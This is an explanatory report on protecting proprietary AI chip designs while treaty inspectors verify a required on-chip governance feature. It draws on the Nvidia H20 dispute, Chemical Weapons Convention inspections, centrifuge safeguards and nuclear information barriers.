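# Protecting proprietary chip designs when treaty inspectors verify a required feature

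## What inspectors need to see and what chip designers keep secret

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the large matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation in training and running AI models. Training an advanced model takes thousands of them, and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture the best ones. Several researchers have therefore proposed that states limit dangerous AI development partly through the hardware. An international agreement would require each AI chip to contain a verification feature, which is a circuit that reports what the chip is doing, lets outsiders check its owner's claims, or stops the chip from doing more than the agreement allows. No such agreement appears to be in force. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sorted twenty proposed mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty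 would need most are also the least mature.

If states agreed on a feature anyway, each would send inspectors to confirm that the other's chips contain it and that it works. The best evidence is in the design files. Those files are also among the most valuable things that a chip developer (the company that designs the chip) owns, and parts of them belong to other firms. The developer therefore wants to show as little as it can to inspectors, who want to see enough to be sure.

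The running example here is an accelerator of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, with about 80 billion transistors. A security block of 4 square millimetres in one corner counts the chip's operations and halts it when a licence runs out. The block's size is an assumption, but a reasonable one. Ansari describes a design by the researcher James Petrie for licence-checking blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each. Ten thousand of them spread across an Nvidia H100 would add at most 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the chip's 80 billion. The inspectors are interested in the security block, and nearly everything the developer wants to hide is in the other 796 square millimetres.

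### From description to die

Engineers begin by writing a hardware description in a language such as Verilog. The text looks like a computer program and specifies what the circuit does on each tick of its clock. The design is most readable in this form because signals are named, blocks are clearly separated, and comments explain why engineers chose a particular arrangement. A competitor with this text could learn how the accelerator schedules its arithmetic and moves data to and from memory. They could also edit the text and have a modified chip made in a different factory.

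Design software then turns the text into a netlist, a list of the circuit's logic gates and the connections between them. The software removes the comments and merges and rearranges logic to make the circuit smaller or faster. For a chip of this size, the netlist can contain billions of gates. It's tedious to read, but it still contains the circuit's whole function, and an analyst with good tools can recover much of the structure.

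Other software then positions every gate and routes the wires, producing the layout, a geometric drawing of each layer of the chip. Someone with the layout can reconstruct the netlist, so the layout reveals everything the netlist does, plus the physical arrangement the developer used to reach the chip's speed and power figures. It also shows the shapes of the standard gates that the foundry, the company that manufactures the chip, supplies to its customers.

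The foundry uses the layout to make masks, the patterned plates with which a lithography machine prints each layer onto silicon. Before making the masks, the foundry distorts the shapes in the layout so that they print correctly. Anyone who obtained the masks would get the layout and much of the foundry's know-how about those corrections.

Every die printed from one set of masks carries the same circuit, so anyone who buys the chip already has the layout in physical form. The layout is protected by the labour of extracting it through delayering, which means removing the layers one at a time and imaging each. This destroys the chip. The layout does not show the keys and settings that the manufacturer writes into individual chips after production, or the firmware (built-in software) that the chip loads when it starts.

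### Four kinds of check

The cheapest check does not require access to the design files. Inspectors power up the chip, feed it inputs and see whether the feature behaves as specified. The developer has to provide some chips and a document explaining how to communicate with the feature. In the running example, inspectors could let the licence expire and confirm that the accelerator stops. They could not rule out a secret exception, such as the block ignoring its licence whenever it receives one particular 128-bit number. A tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

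Inspectors can also compare a chip with a reference chip (often called a golden chip) that all sides have accepted as genuine. They measure the power draw, timing or radio emissions of both chips, or take images of both, and look for differences. Again, the developer hands over a chip but no files. However, comparison can't show that the reference chip itself is sound, so someone must establish that first by other means. If the reference has a backdoor, a hidden way around the feature, every faithful copy has it too and passes.

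Comparing chips with their layout requires the developer to disclose more. Inspectors pick chips at random, strip them layer by layer, and compare images of the layers with the layout file for the whole die, or at least for the region they are examining. A match shows that the factory built the circuit the developer declared, but not what that circuit does.

That requires inspectors to analyse the netlist. They trace which gates can influence the feature, search for inputs that would switch it off and, if the block is small enough, prove mathematically that it always follows its specification. This is by far the most intrusive check. In principle it needs only the netlist, but inspectors facing billions of unnamed gates would also ask for the hardware description and the documentation.

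Inspectors can draw a conclusion about a chip's behaviour only by combining these checks. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), they would have to establish that the manufactured layout precisely matches the claimed layout, and that the claimed layout corresponds to the claimed netlist. They would also have to establish that the layout contains no analogue extras, which are components that work on continuously varying voltages or charges and so don't appear in a list of logic gates.

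### Whose secrets they are

The developer's own secrets mostly concern how it arranges the arithmetic units, feeds them with data and keeps the chip within its power limit. But developers rarely design an entire chip themselves. They license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores from the British company Arm, or memory and network interfaces from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence. A licensor may deliver its block as a finished piece of layout, or as an encrypted description that design software can process but the developer's engineers cannot read. In those cases, even a willing developer has no readable description to give the inspectors.

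Synopsys and Cadence also sell design software, so they and other software vendors have a separate stake in inspections. Inspectors could check a netlist by generating it again from the hardware description, but they would need the same versions of the same tools and the developer's settings. Licences commonly restrict who may run these tools.

Under confidentiality agreements, a foundry gives its customers a kit of design rules, transistor models and gate layouts for its manufacturing process, and a chip layout for a leading process reveals much of that kit. A developer therefore cannot waive all the secrecy in its chip alone. An American accelerator may contain a British processor core and be made in a Taiwanese factory, and a treaty between the United States and China would not by itself release any of the companies involved from their confidentiality agreements.

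### When the designer is a suspect

Hardware security research often addresses an easier problem than treaty verification. As Baker and colleagues note, it commonly treats the manufacturer, or the firm that assembles and tests the chips, as the possible attacker. The designer is the victim, so its files serve as the trusted reference, and a chip that matches them is considered secure.

Inspectors from rival states have to establish that a chip matches its declared design and, separately, that the declared design has no backdoor. The developer operates under the laws of one state, which may want chips that pass inspection but let it break the agreement. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that opponents are governments that have physical access to the chips and might spend billions of dollars on getting around verification.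 Such a government could have the developer write a backdoor into the hardware description, without tampering with anything at the factory. The backdoor would then be carried into the netlist, the layout, the masks and every die. Inspectors who compared the chip with the layout would find a perfect match because both would contain the backdoor.

A backdoor in the design appears in every copy of the chip, so inspectors could find it by examining a single chip, if they could recognise it. A cheat could instead leave the required feature out of only some chips, in which case inspectors would need to sample. If 5% of a large batch lacked the feature, they would have to examine 59 randomly chosen chips for a 95% chance of finding at least one without it.

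Some problems lie outside the circuit's logic gates. The developer normally holds the keys that authorise firmware updates, so it could ship a compliant circuit and a year later send it firmware that violates the agreement. Baker and colleagues conclude that the agreement would need a way to revoke such keys. A developer might understate a chip's performance, which would make any estimate of a data centre's computing capacity unreliable. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of a decoy. In the running example, inspectors might examine all 4 square millimetres of the security block and find a flawless, well-known design that has no control over the rest of the chip.

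### What the proposals ask for

Scher and Thiergart write that international inspectors may have to evaluate chip designs for backdoors, then confirm that a small number of randomly selected chips implement the intended design. They expect that several such tests may be necessary during a chip's development. To protect secrecy, they suggest using only a few experts from each country, working under strong information security. These experts would still see everything they evaluate, and some of them would work for the rival state.

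Baker and colleagues break the work into four steps: the relevant parts of a design may need to be disclosed, authenticated, tested for vulnerabilities and fixed. They apply these steps to everything from the inspectors' software down to the silicon.

Baker and colleagues list several ways to disclose a chip's design: using open-source components, publishing the proprietary design, having firms that the inspecting side trusts design and make the chip, or disclosing through a technology that preserves confidentiality. They warn that such a technology is only as good as the hardware it runs on, which inspectors need independent grounds to trust. Inspectors could authenticate the silicon by delayering and scanning a random sample of chips, or by watching the chips being made. The testing methods are mathematical proof for narrow designs, attacks by hired experts, and ordinary test cases. Baker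 and colleagues describe all of these authentication and testing methods as technically ambitious.

Hardware differs most from software at the fourth step. Engineers typically cannot patch a flaw in a chip's gates the way they can patch a program, so the parties have to revoke the chip's keys, stop using it or verify compliance in some other way. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre processors that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. That is a strong reason to inspect a design before anyone manufactures it in quantity.

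Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scanned layout matches a hardware description as an open research problem. Developers already run similar checks on their own files, comparing the description with the netlist and the netlist with the layout. An inspector would start from microscope images, which may contain errors, and would have no reason to trust the files in between. Rerunning the design software is an alternative, but Baker and colleagues point out that it may not give the same output twice and that a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. They still think the necessary disclosures may be smaller than they first appear.

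### China's questions about the H20

A government has already made a version of this demand of a chipmaker, without a treaty. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less advanced AI chip that the company sold in China. According to the regulator's statement, quoted by TRT World, Nvidia was to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and submit supporting documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. The summons came about two weeks after the US government had let H20 sales to China resume.

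Nvidia replied the same day that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. Within a week it published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) attributes to the company's chief security officer, David Reber Jr. The post denies that such functions exist and argues against ever adding them. Its main example is the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Much of the argument concerns secret controls that operate without the user's consent, and this part would not apply to a feature that both sides had agreed on and declared. The objection that any built-in control is a single point of failure would still apply.

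The denial gives a suspicious state little evidence about the H20, since a company hiding a backdoor would publish the same words. Nvidia's claim was also harder to prove than a claim that a feature is present. A developer can prove that a chip has a feature by showing it, but would have to open the whole chip to inspection to prove that it contains nothing else.

The public actions that followed concerned purchases. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work. In January 2026 China cleared three of its largest technology companies to buy a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, according to a Reuters report that the Washington Examiner cites. Neither decision was a technical finding about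 either chip.

The question of what Nvidia could build came up again in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a member of Congress, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could implement location tracking. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. The remark would be unlikely to reassure a regulator who was suspicious in 2025, although being able to add a function does not show that Nvidia had hidden one in the H20.

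Foster was talking about the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exporters equip advanced chips with a way of detecting diversion. It was not yet law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to put three chip-export bills into the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act had been one of the three candidates since July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) shows from the bill's text that the version a House committee passed in March would accept software or on-site audits as well as hardware. Exporters could therefore comply without putting a new circuit into any chip.

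### Five answers and three disagreements

Five main methods can give inspectors their evidence while protecting the design. Under managed access, the host (the state whose territory or industry is being inspected) may limit what inspectors see, provided it offers other evidence of compliance. An information barrier is a machine that examines the secret material and shows inspectors only an agreed result, such as yes or no. States could also give the whole design to a third party that both sides trust. A cryptographic commitment is a short value that locks in a file's contents without revealing them, and cryptographic proofs can establish facts about the hidden file. Finally, the developer could publish the design of the verification feature and keep the rest of the chip secret. People who favour different methods tend to disagree about how much of the chip inspectors must examine, whether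 anyone can match a finished chip to a design they are not allowed to see, and how much harm a leak would do.

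## Managed access: inspection within agreed limits

Under managed access, inspectors visit the place where the secrets are kept, and the host may cover some things before they look. The great advantage of human inspectors is that they can follow up on what they see. An engineer who notices a wire leaving the security block in an odd direction can ask where it goes, ask to see the other end, and judge whether the explanation makes sense. A machine running a fixed test can check only what its builders anticipated. Managed access also needs no new technology, and governments have already written detailed rules for it in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states.

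Proposals for AI treaties already borrow from those rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would use challenge inspections, the convention's procedure for suspected violations, to help find undeclared AI chips. It would also give inspectors continuing physical access to chips until tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms exist, and it lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks. Managed access addresses, room by room, what Harack, Trager and colleagues call the transparency-security tradeoff in *Verification for International AI Governance*: states believe that the openness they need to demonstrate compliance makes them less secure.

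### A challenge inspection, step by step

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections for the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most are routine checks of sites that states have declared. A challenge inspection can take place at any facility, declared or not, where a member suspects a violation, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

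*Article IX. Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection and obliges the accused state to accept it. The inspection goes ahead unless the OPCW's Executive Council, a committee of member states, votes within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous or abusive. Stopping it takes a three-quarters majority, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. An AI agreement with few members would need another way to filter requests. The council that Scher and colleagues propose would start with only the United States and China, so if one accused the other, neither could vote under this rule.

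The rest of the procedure is in the convention's verification annex, under *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has put online. The request must give the site, the point of entry into the country, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The OPCW's Director-General then picks a team, which may not include citizens of either state. The accusing state may propose an observer. The host can refuse the observer, but the final report will record the refusal.

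Next comes the perimeter. The accuser draws a line around the area it wants inspected, at least 10 metres outside any building and without cutting through an existing security fence. A host that dislikes the line may propose another, which must enclose the whole of the original. Haggling can therefore keep inspectors at a distance for a few days but cannot shrink the area they came to see. The treaty limits how long each stage may take:

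| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before the team's arrival in the country | The host learns which site the team will inspect |
| 12 hours after arrival | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 hours after arrival | The host accepts the perimeter or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after arrival | The host has brought the team to the perimeter |
| 108 hours after arrival | The host gives access inside the perimeter |
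| After 84 hours of inspection | The team stops, unless the host agrees to an extension |

A host that used all the time allowed could have five days between the warning and the inspectors' entry. It has much less time at declared industrial sites, where the team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of arriving in the country and then receives a briefing of at most three hours.

To stop the host from removing evidence in the meantime, inspectors film the exits and may check departing vehicles, but they are not allowed to search people or private cars. This limit is tolerable when the evidence is a chemical reactor, but a chip design fits on a drive in someone's pocket. Inspectors of chip designs would need a way other than watching the exits to tell whether the developer had swapped the files before they arrived.

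Inside the perimeter, the two sides negotiate access place by place. The host must allow as much access as it can, subject to constitutional protections for property and against searches. It may also take measures needed for national security, but it may not use any of these grounds to conceal a violation. The protective measures listed in Part X include removing papers from offices, shrouding equipment and logging off computers. In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

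Two of the listed measures are more relevant to chips. Under random selective access, the host lets inspectors enter only a certain number or percentage of buildings, but the inspectors choose which. The host cannot know their choice in advance, so it risks discovery wherever it hides something. The same method can apply to rooms inside one building. The other measure limits chemical analysis. Inspectors may take a sample, but the host can insist that they test it only for the presence or absence of chemicals on the convention's lists and of their breakdown products. Inspectors can then check for traces of a nerve agent without learning anything about the company's new pesticide.

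If the host hides something from inspectors, it must make every reasonable effort to show that it has nothing to do with the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a shroud or letting inspectors look into a room from the doorway. If the host refuses, nobody can force it to give access. But the inspectors' final report must assess how much access and cooperation they received, and it goes to every member of the convention. The host sees a draft first and can point out confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons, and the OPCW decides whether to remove it.

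### Keeping the secrets that inspectors do see

Shrouds protect only what inspectors do not see. The convention protects the information they do see through a second set of rules, OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may request only the information they need for their task and may not record what they learn incidentally. Information is confidential if the state it came from designates it as such. OPCW must also notify that state at least 30 days before giving an employee access to its confidential information.

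Plans and photographs that inspectors need only for a particular site can stay locked up at that site. This provision would suit chip designs especially well. A developer could keep its layout on its own computers in its own building and let inspectors study it on a screen.

Staff must not disclose confidential information, even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. Five years is a long time for one accelerator, but licensed blocks and manufacturing processes can stay in commercial use for longer.

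The remedies for a leak are weaker than the rules against it. The Director-General must investigate if there is enough indication of a breach or if a member state alleges one, and must discipline staff who broke the rules. In serious cases, the Director-General can also lift their immunity so that a national court could hear a case against them. A commission handles breaches that involve both a state and the OPCW. It began with twenty members elected for two years, according to OPCW's *Report of the First Meeting of the Commission* (1997). The OPCW is not liable for anything its staff leak, and the annex gives companies no claim of their own. Under the same rules, a chip developer would have to persuade its government to complain, and even a successful complaint might not bring the developer any money.

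The OPCW has used the procedure against two of its own former inspectors. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) covers their conduct in relation to the inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, in 2018. Investigators concluded that one had given university professors a USB drive with files from the highest of the organisation's three secrecy classes, and that the other had kept discussing confidential material with OPCW staff after leaving. An unauthorised assessment by the first inspector had appeared on a website in May 2019. After seven months and 29 interviews, the investigators could not establish who had sent it there, and neither former inspector cooperated. The OPCW announced more training, yearly declarations by staff and a review of its rules.

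The leak of the Douma files shows the limits of punishing leaks afterwards, although the files were not trade secrets and the dispute was about the OPCW's own findings. A chip's hardware description fits on a USB drive, and once a competitor has it, disciplining the leaker will not get it back.

### Routine visits and the inspection nobody has requested

The convention's routine industrial inspections had reached 3,000 by August 2015, according to Diplomat Magazine's *The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) today* (2015). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records 149 OPCW visits between 1997 and 2025 to British sites in the three categories that cover most commercial chemistry. Britain received five routine inspections of all kinds in 2025, and all ended without incident or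 unresolved issues. One included sampling and analysis, the part that companies with secret processes have most reason to fear.

This is good evidence that an industry can operate under foreign inspection for decades. It is weaker evidence that secrets are safe, since a company might never learn that a competitor's new process came from something an inspector remembered. Routine inspectors also mainly check whether a site's activities match its declaration. They do not need to know why one company's process gives a better yield than another's, whereas an inspector looking for a backdoor in a chip has to understand how part of the design works.

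Challenge inspections have no such record because none has taken place. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) says that no member had requested one since 1997, and no member appears to have done so between then and early December 2026. States have preferred other missions, including years of improvised work in Syria. The rules on shrouds, perimeters and random access have been practised in many exercises, but no government accused of cheating has had to apply them.

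States have had occasion to request a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have requested one in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. In March 2026, five European states used a milder Article IX procedure to ask Russia for clarification, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Russia replied eight days later, within the ten-day limit, and France raised the matter again in May.

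The right to a challenge inspection has gone unused for decades, perhaps because the threat of one deters cheating, or perhaps because governments avoid an inspection that would seem to clear the accused if it found nothing. The record fits both explanations. This long disuse is a reason to make chip inspections routine, with every new design due for one, so that an inspection does not imply an accusation.

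Meeting a deadline of a few hours depends on routine preparation. According to the OPCW's update, by the end of May 2025, 51 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had provided no information on radio frequencies for the inspection teams.

### Centrifuges behind panels

The closest precedent for inspecting a machine whose design is secret is the uranium centrifuge. It spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate out the lighter isotope, uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction. One machine enriches the gas only slightly, so operators pipe hundreds or thousands together into a cascade. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, and bombs typically use about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) must therefore verify that a civilian plant produces only what it has declared.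 Operators want to hide the rotors and bearings from competitors, and their governments want to hide them from any state that might build a secret plant.

In the early 1980s the Hexapartite Safeguards Project looked for a compromise. It brought together the United States, Japan, Australia and the three partners in the enrichment company Urenco (Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands), along with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Operators would have preferred to keep inspectors out of the cascade halls and let them measure the uranium entering and leaving. Those measurements can account for the declared uranium, but they might miss an operator who secretly fed in extra uranium or rearranged pipes to enrich uranium further.

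The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access, which lets inspectors enter the cascade halls a limited number of times a year without warning. The operator must let them in within two hours. In that time staff can put away documents and cover sensitive equipment, but they could not easily undo a change to the pipework. The machines stay closed throughout the visit, and the inspectors follow an agreed route, look at the pipes and valves, and take radiation measurements. Since the 1990s they have also been able to wipe surfaces for dust, in which a laboratory can detect single particles of highly enriched uranium.

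In 2004 Brazil refused to let IAEA inspectors see the centrifuges at its enrichment plant in Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. The Brazilian navy had developed the centrifuges, and Brazil had put panels around them. Brazil said it was protecting its technology, but some outside experts suspected that it wanted to hide where the design came from. Late that year the two sides agreed that the centrifuges would stay covered while inspectors got a better view of the pipes and valves around them. The plant opened officially in 2006.

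Inspectors can learn a good deal about a uranium enrichment plant without seeing its centrifuge rotors. If the amount of uranium going in matches the amount coming out, the pipes are arranged as declared, and the dust contains nothing enriched beyond the declared level, the plant is very probably doing what its operator says. Inspectors are less able to tell how efficient each centrifuge is, and a plant with better centrifuges than its operator admits could make bomb material faster if the operator decided to. Inspectors could also fail to notice if a chip developer understated its chip's performance.

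Covering the centrifuges worked because of the physics of enrichment. All the uranium that enters a centrifuge comes out again, so an inspector can measure it before and after it passes behind the panel. Enrichment also leaves traces that are hard to clean up. The forbidden use requires changes to a whole cascade, most of which inspectors can see.

### The biological weapons protocol

Managed access has also failed to win an industry's support. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections, and by spring 2001 the chairman, Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had given them a complete draft. The draft required states to declare certain facilities, provided for visits to some of them, and allowed investigations of suspected violations. Its confidentiality rules resembled those for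 chemical weapons. Each state could take the measures it considered necessary to protect confidential information, and the head of the new organisation would be responsible for keeping that information safe.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, said that the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had raised similar objections for years. A company's most valuable secret might be a strain of microbe or the exact conditions in which it grows, and an inspector could carry a living strain away on a swab. Companies also feared that unanswered questions after an inspection would damage their reputations, even if they had done nothing wrong.

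The objection that inspections would be ineffective was at least as serious. The same fermenter can make a vaccine one month and a weapon the next, and a cheater could clean it before the inspectors arrived. On this view, companies would have risked their secrets in return for very little security.

Supporters of the protocol could point to practice inspections that Britain and several other countries had run at commercial and research sites. These generally suggested that a well-prepared host could show what a site was for without giving up its secrets. Supporters also noted that in routine visits the host would have had the final say over access, and inspectors could not have taken samples without its consent. Drug companies already let in government regulators, who saw far more of their processes. The chemical industry was subject to a stricter regime, which its main American trade association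 had supported.

The trials are fair evidence that a host can protect its secrets. They are much weaker evidence about whether inspectors can catch cheats, because the sites had volunteered and had no cheating to hide. The reply about regulators is also weaker than it looks, since a company that trusts its own country's drug regulator won't necessarily trust a team that may include people from a rival state.

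The two American objections also conflicted. Giving inspectors more access would have made the protocol better at finding weapons but worse at protecting business secrets. Restricting access, as the industry wanted and American negotiators had themselves often urged, made the protocol easier to dismiss as useless. The talks collapsed in 2001, leaving the convention without inspectors.

Chip developers have more in common with the drug companies than with the chemical manufacturers, because even a small leak can give away everything. A microbe can multiply from a single cell, and a design file can be copied in seconds. A chip inspection regime would face the same two objections, so its drafters would need to show that inspectors could both find violations and protect secrets.

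### What a developer could cover on the example chip

Suppose inspectors visit the developer of the 800-square-millimetre accelerator and study its layout on the developer's own workstations, in a room without cameras or network connections. The inspectors must see all of the 4-square-millimetre security block. They must also see the full length of the wires that carry the operation counts into the block and the stop signal out of it, because even a perfect block is useless if the stop wire is disconnected. These wires run through the parts of the chip that the developer most wants to hide.

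The convention's rule about perimeters is a helpful model. As a perimeter may not cut through an existing security fence, the boundary of the visible region should not cut through a working unit of the circuit. If the stop signal acts on the unit that hands out work to the arithmetic circuits, the inspectors should see that whole unit. A possible division of the chip looks like this:

| Part of the chip | Could the developer mask it? | Evidence it could offer instead |
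|---|---|---|
| Security block, with its clock, power and reset lines | No | None would be enough |
| Wires for operation counts and the stop signal, and the circuits at their far ends | No | None would be enough |
| Key storage, firmware loader and test ports | Only the keys themselves | A demonstration that the chip rejects unauthorised firmware |
| Arithmetic units and on-chip memory | Mostly | One open copy of each repeated unit, and an on-screen comparison with the others |
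| Licensed processor cores and interfaces | Yes, if the licensor insists | A list of every wire that crosses the boundary, and a comparison with the licensor's own file |
| The foundry's gate shapes | Yes | Labelled boxes in place of the shapes, with spot checks on a few |

If the visible parts came to 40 square millimetres, which is only a guess, 95% of the chip would stay covered. The developer could also give live demonstrations, such as letting a licence expire while the chip ran at full load so that inspectors could watch the power consumption fall as the arithmetic units stopped. The inspectors could also question the engineers separately about why a wire takes the route it does.

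The limits of human memory also protect the developer. An inspector without a camera cannot memorize the positions of 80 billion transistors, and so cannot reproduce the file that a competitor would need to send to a factory. But an experienced engineer might need only an afternoon to notice a clever way of feeding data to the arithmetic units, and could remember it without carrying anything out that a search would find. The mask should therefore cover the parts whose general arrangement is valuable, even at low magnification.

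Chip inspections would need a longer timetable. A limit of 84 hours may be enough to walk through a chemical plant, but analysing a security block gate by gate could take weeks. A longer visit would disrupt a chip developer less than a factory, because nobody has to stop production while inspectors work in a reading room. Surprise also matters less, because the circuits in a chip do not change after manufacture. Inspectors can take chips from the market and check later whether the layout they saw was the real one, if they have a reliable way to match the two.

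Random selective access transfers badly to a single design, because the inspectors' chance of opening the part with a small hidden circuit is the same as the share of the layout they see. If the 796 square millimetres outside the security block are divided into one-millimetre squares and the inspectors open 80 at random, they have about a 10% chance of opening the one where the developer has hidden a backdoor. After ten visits, each with a new random choice, the chance rises to about 65%, but by then the developer has also revealed about 65% of the layout. Even if the inspectors open the right square, they still have to recognise the few transistors that do not belong among about 100 million.

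A covered region of a chip differs most from a covered centrifuge in what it can hide. A circuit that recognises one particular 128-bit number needs about a thousand transistors. At the example chip's average density, it would occupy about 10 square micrometres, or one part in 80 million of the die. It could sit unused through every demonstration, and it would leave no trace comparable to the dust from enriched uranium. Inspectors would also have no equivalent of the uranium balance, which compares the material entering and leaving a plant, because information can enter a covered region as ordinary data and come out as a command to ignore the licence.

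The developer can reduce the problem by designing the chip for inspection. If the stop signal cuts power to the arithmetic units at a point inspectors can see, a circuit hidden under the mask has fewer ways to keep those units running. The inspectors would then have to establish that no other supply reaches the units, and that nothing under the mask can tamper with the operation counts before they reach the security block. Both questions are much narrower than what 760 square millimetres of hidden circuitry might do, although inspectors cannot answer them from the developer's list of wires alone.

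## Information barriers: a machine sees the design and reports yes or no

With an information barrier, a machine examines the parts of the chip that would go unexamined under managed access because the developer covers them. The machine shows the inspectors only an agreed result.

In *AI Verification*, an article for the law and national security website Lawfare, Harack (2026) points out that human inspectors notice things around them and can recall them later. This is much of the case for replacing them with machines. Engineers can write a program that stores and transmits only what the task requires, and all parties can read all of its code before it runs. Harack concludes that the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty without giving up their secrets.

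A machine can also keep parts of the test secret from the developer. Inspectors may want this because a developer that knew every detail could build something that passes the test and still breaks the agreement. Harack cites a demonstration in which OpenMined (a nonprofit), the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic showed how organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on private data from several of them.

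That demonstration concerned AI systems, not chip designs. Such schemes often use confidential computing, a hardware feature meant to keep data hidden from the computer's owner while a program processes it. Harack thinks this is probably good enough for commercial AI models, but would not rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China. For the most sensitive secrets, Harack suggests a highly secure data centre that both sides oversee.

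### How a warhead barrier works

Governments have worked on this problem longest with nuclear warheads. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find ways for the IAEA to verify plutonium and uranium from dismantled weapons. Converting the material into a form that revealed no secrets would have taken decades, so the partners wanted to verify it before conversion. According to Shea's *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001), the partners considered every possible measurement and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data.

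They decided instead to measure attributes, which are properties that either meet an agreed limit or do not. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) lists the three that the partners chose. The item had to contain plutonium. Its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, which separates weapons plutonium from most plutonium made in power reactors. Its mass of plutonium also had to exceed a limit, which the partners had not yet settled in 2001. The AVNG, a device that Russia later built, used a limit of 2 kilograms.

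Staff put a sealed container into a shielded chamber, where a germanium detector records the energies of the gamma rays coming from it. Each isotope emits its own set of energies, so a computer can work out the ratio of the isotopes. A second detector counts the bursts of neutrons that plutonium-240 gives off when its nuclei split spontaneously. The computer combines the two results to calculate the total mass of plutonium, compares its figures with the limits, and turns on a green or red light for each attribute.

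The rest of the design keeps the measurements inside the machine. Shielded cabinets stop radio signals from getting in or out. The program sits in read-only memory. There is no hard drive, and the measurements go only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Operators have a few simple switches, and the lines to the switches and lights carry data in only one direction. If anyone opens a door during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power, which erases everything the detectors have recorded.

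Inspectors who see only three lights have little reason to trust them. The AVNG therefore also has an open mode, in which staff measure plutonium that isn't secret and a monitor displays the full results. Inspectors can compare these with the known composition of the sample. The comparison is useful only if the machine works the same way when the monitor is off. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues explain that the designers used two computers to ensure this. One controls the display and receives the signals that distinguish secret items from open ones. The other makes the measurements and cannot receive anything from the first, so its program cannot behave differently when the item is secret.

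### What the demonstrations showed

American laboratories demonstrated a first prototype at Los Alamos in June 1999. The following summer they showed Russian visitors a second one, which checked six attributes, including whether the plutonium was symmetrical. This second prototype measured a real nuclear weapon component and displayed only the lights. Langner and colleagues report that both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. The machines gave no diagnostic information in secure mode, and the engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes.

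The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 without a verification agreement, but work on the AVNG continued. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes three days of tests in June 2009 at the Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov. Each morning, Russian staff operated the machine in a secure area while American observers waited in a conference room, connected by telephone. In the afternoon, the observers watched a video of the morning's work. To show that the video was genuine, the staff held up objects the Americans had given them that morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and waved at the camera when asked.

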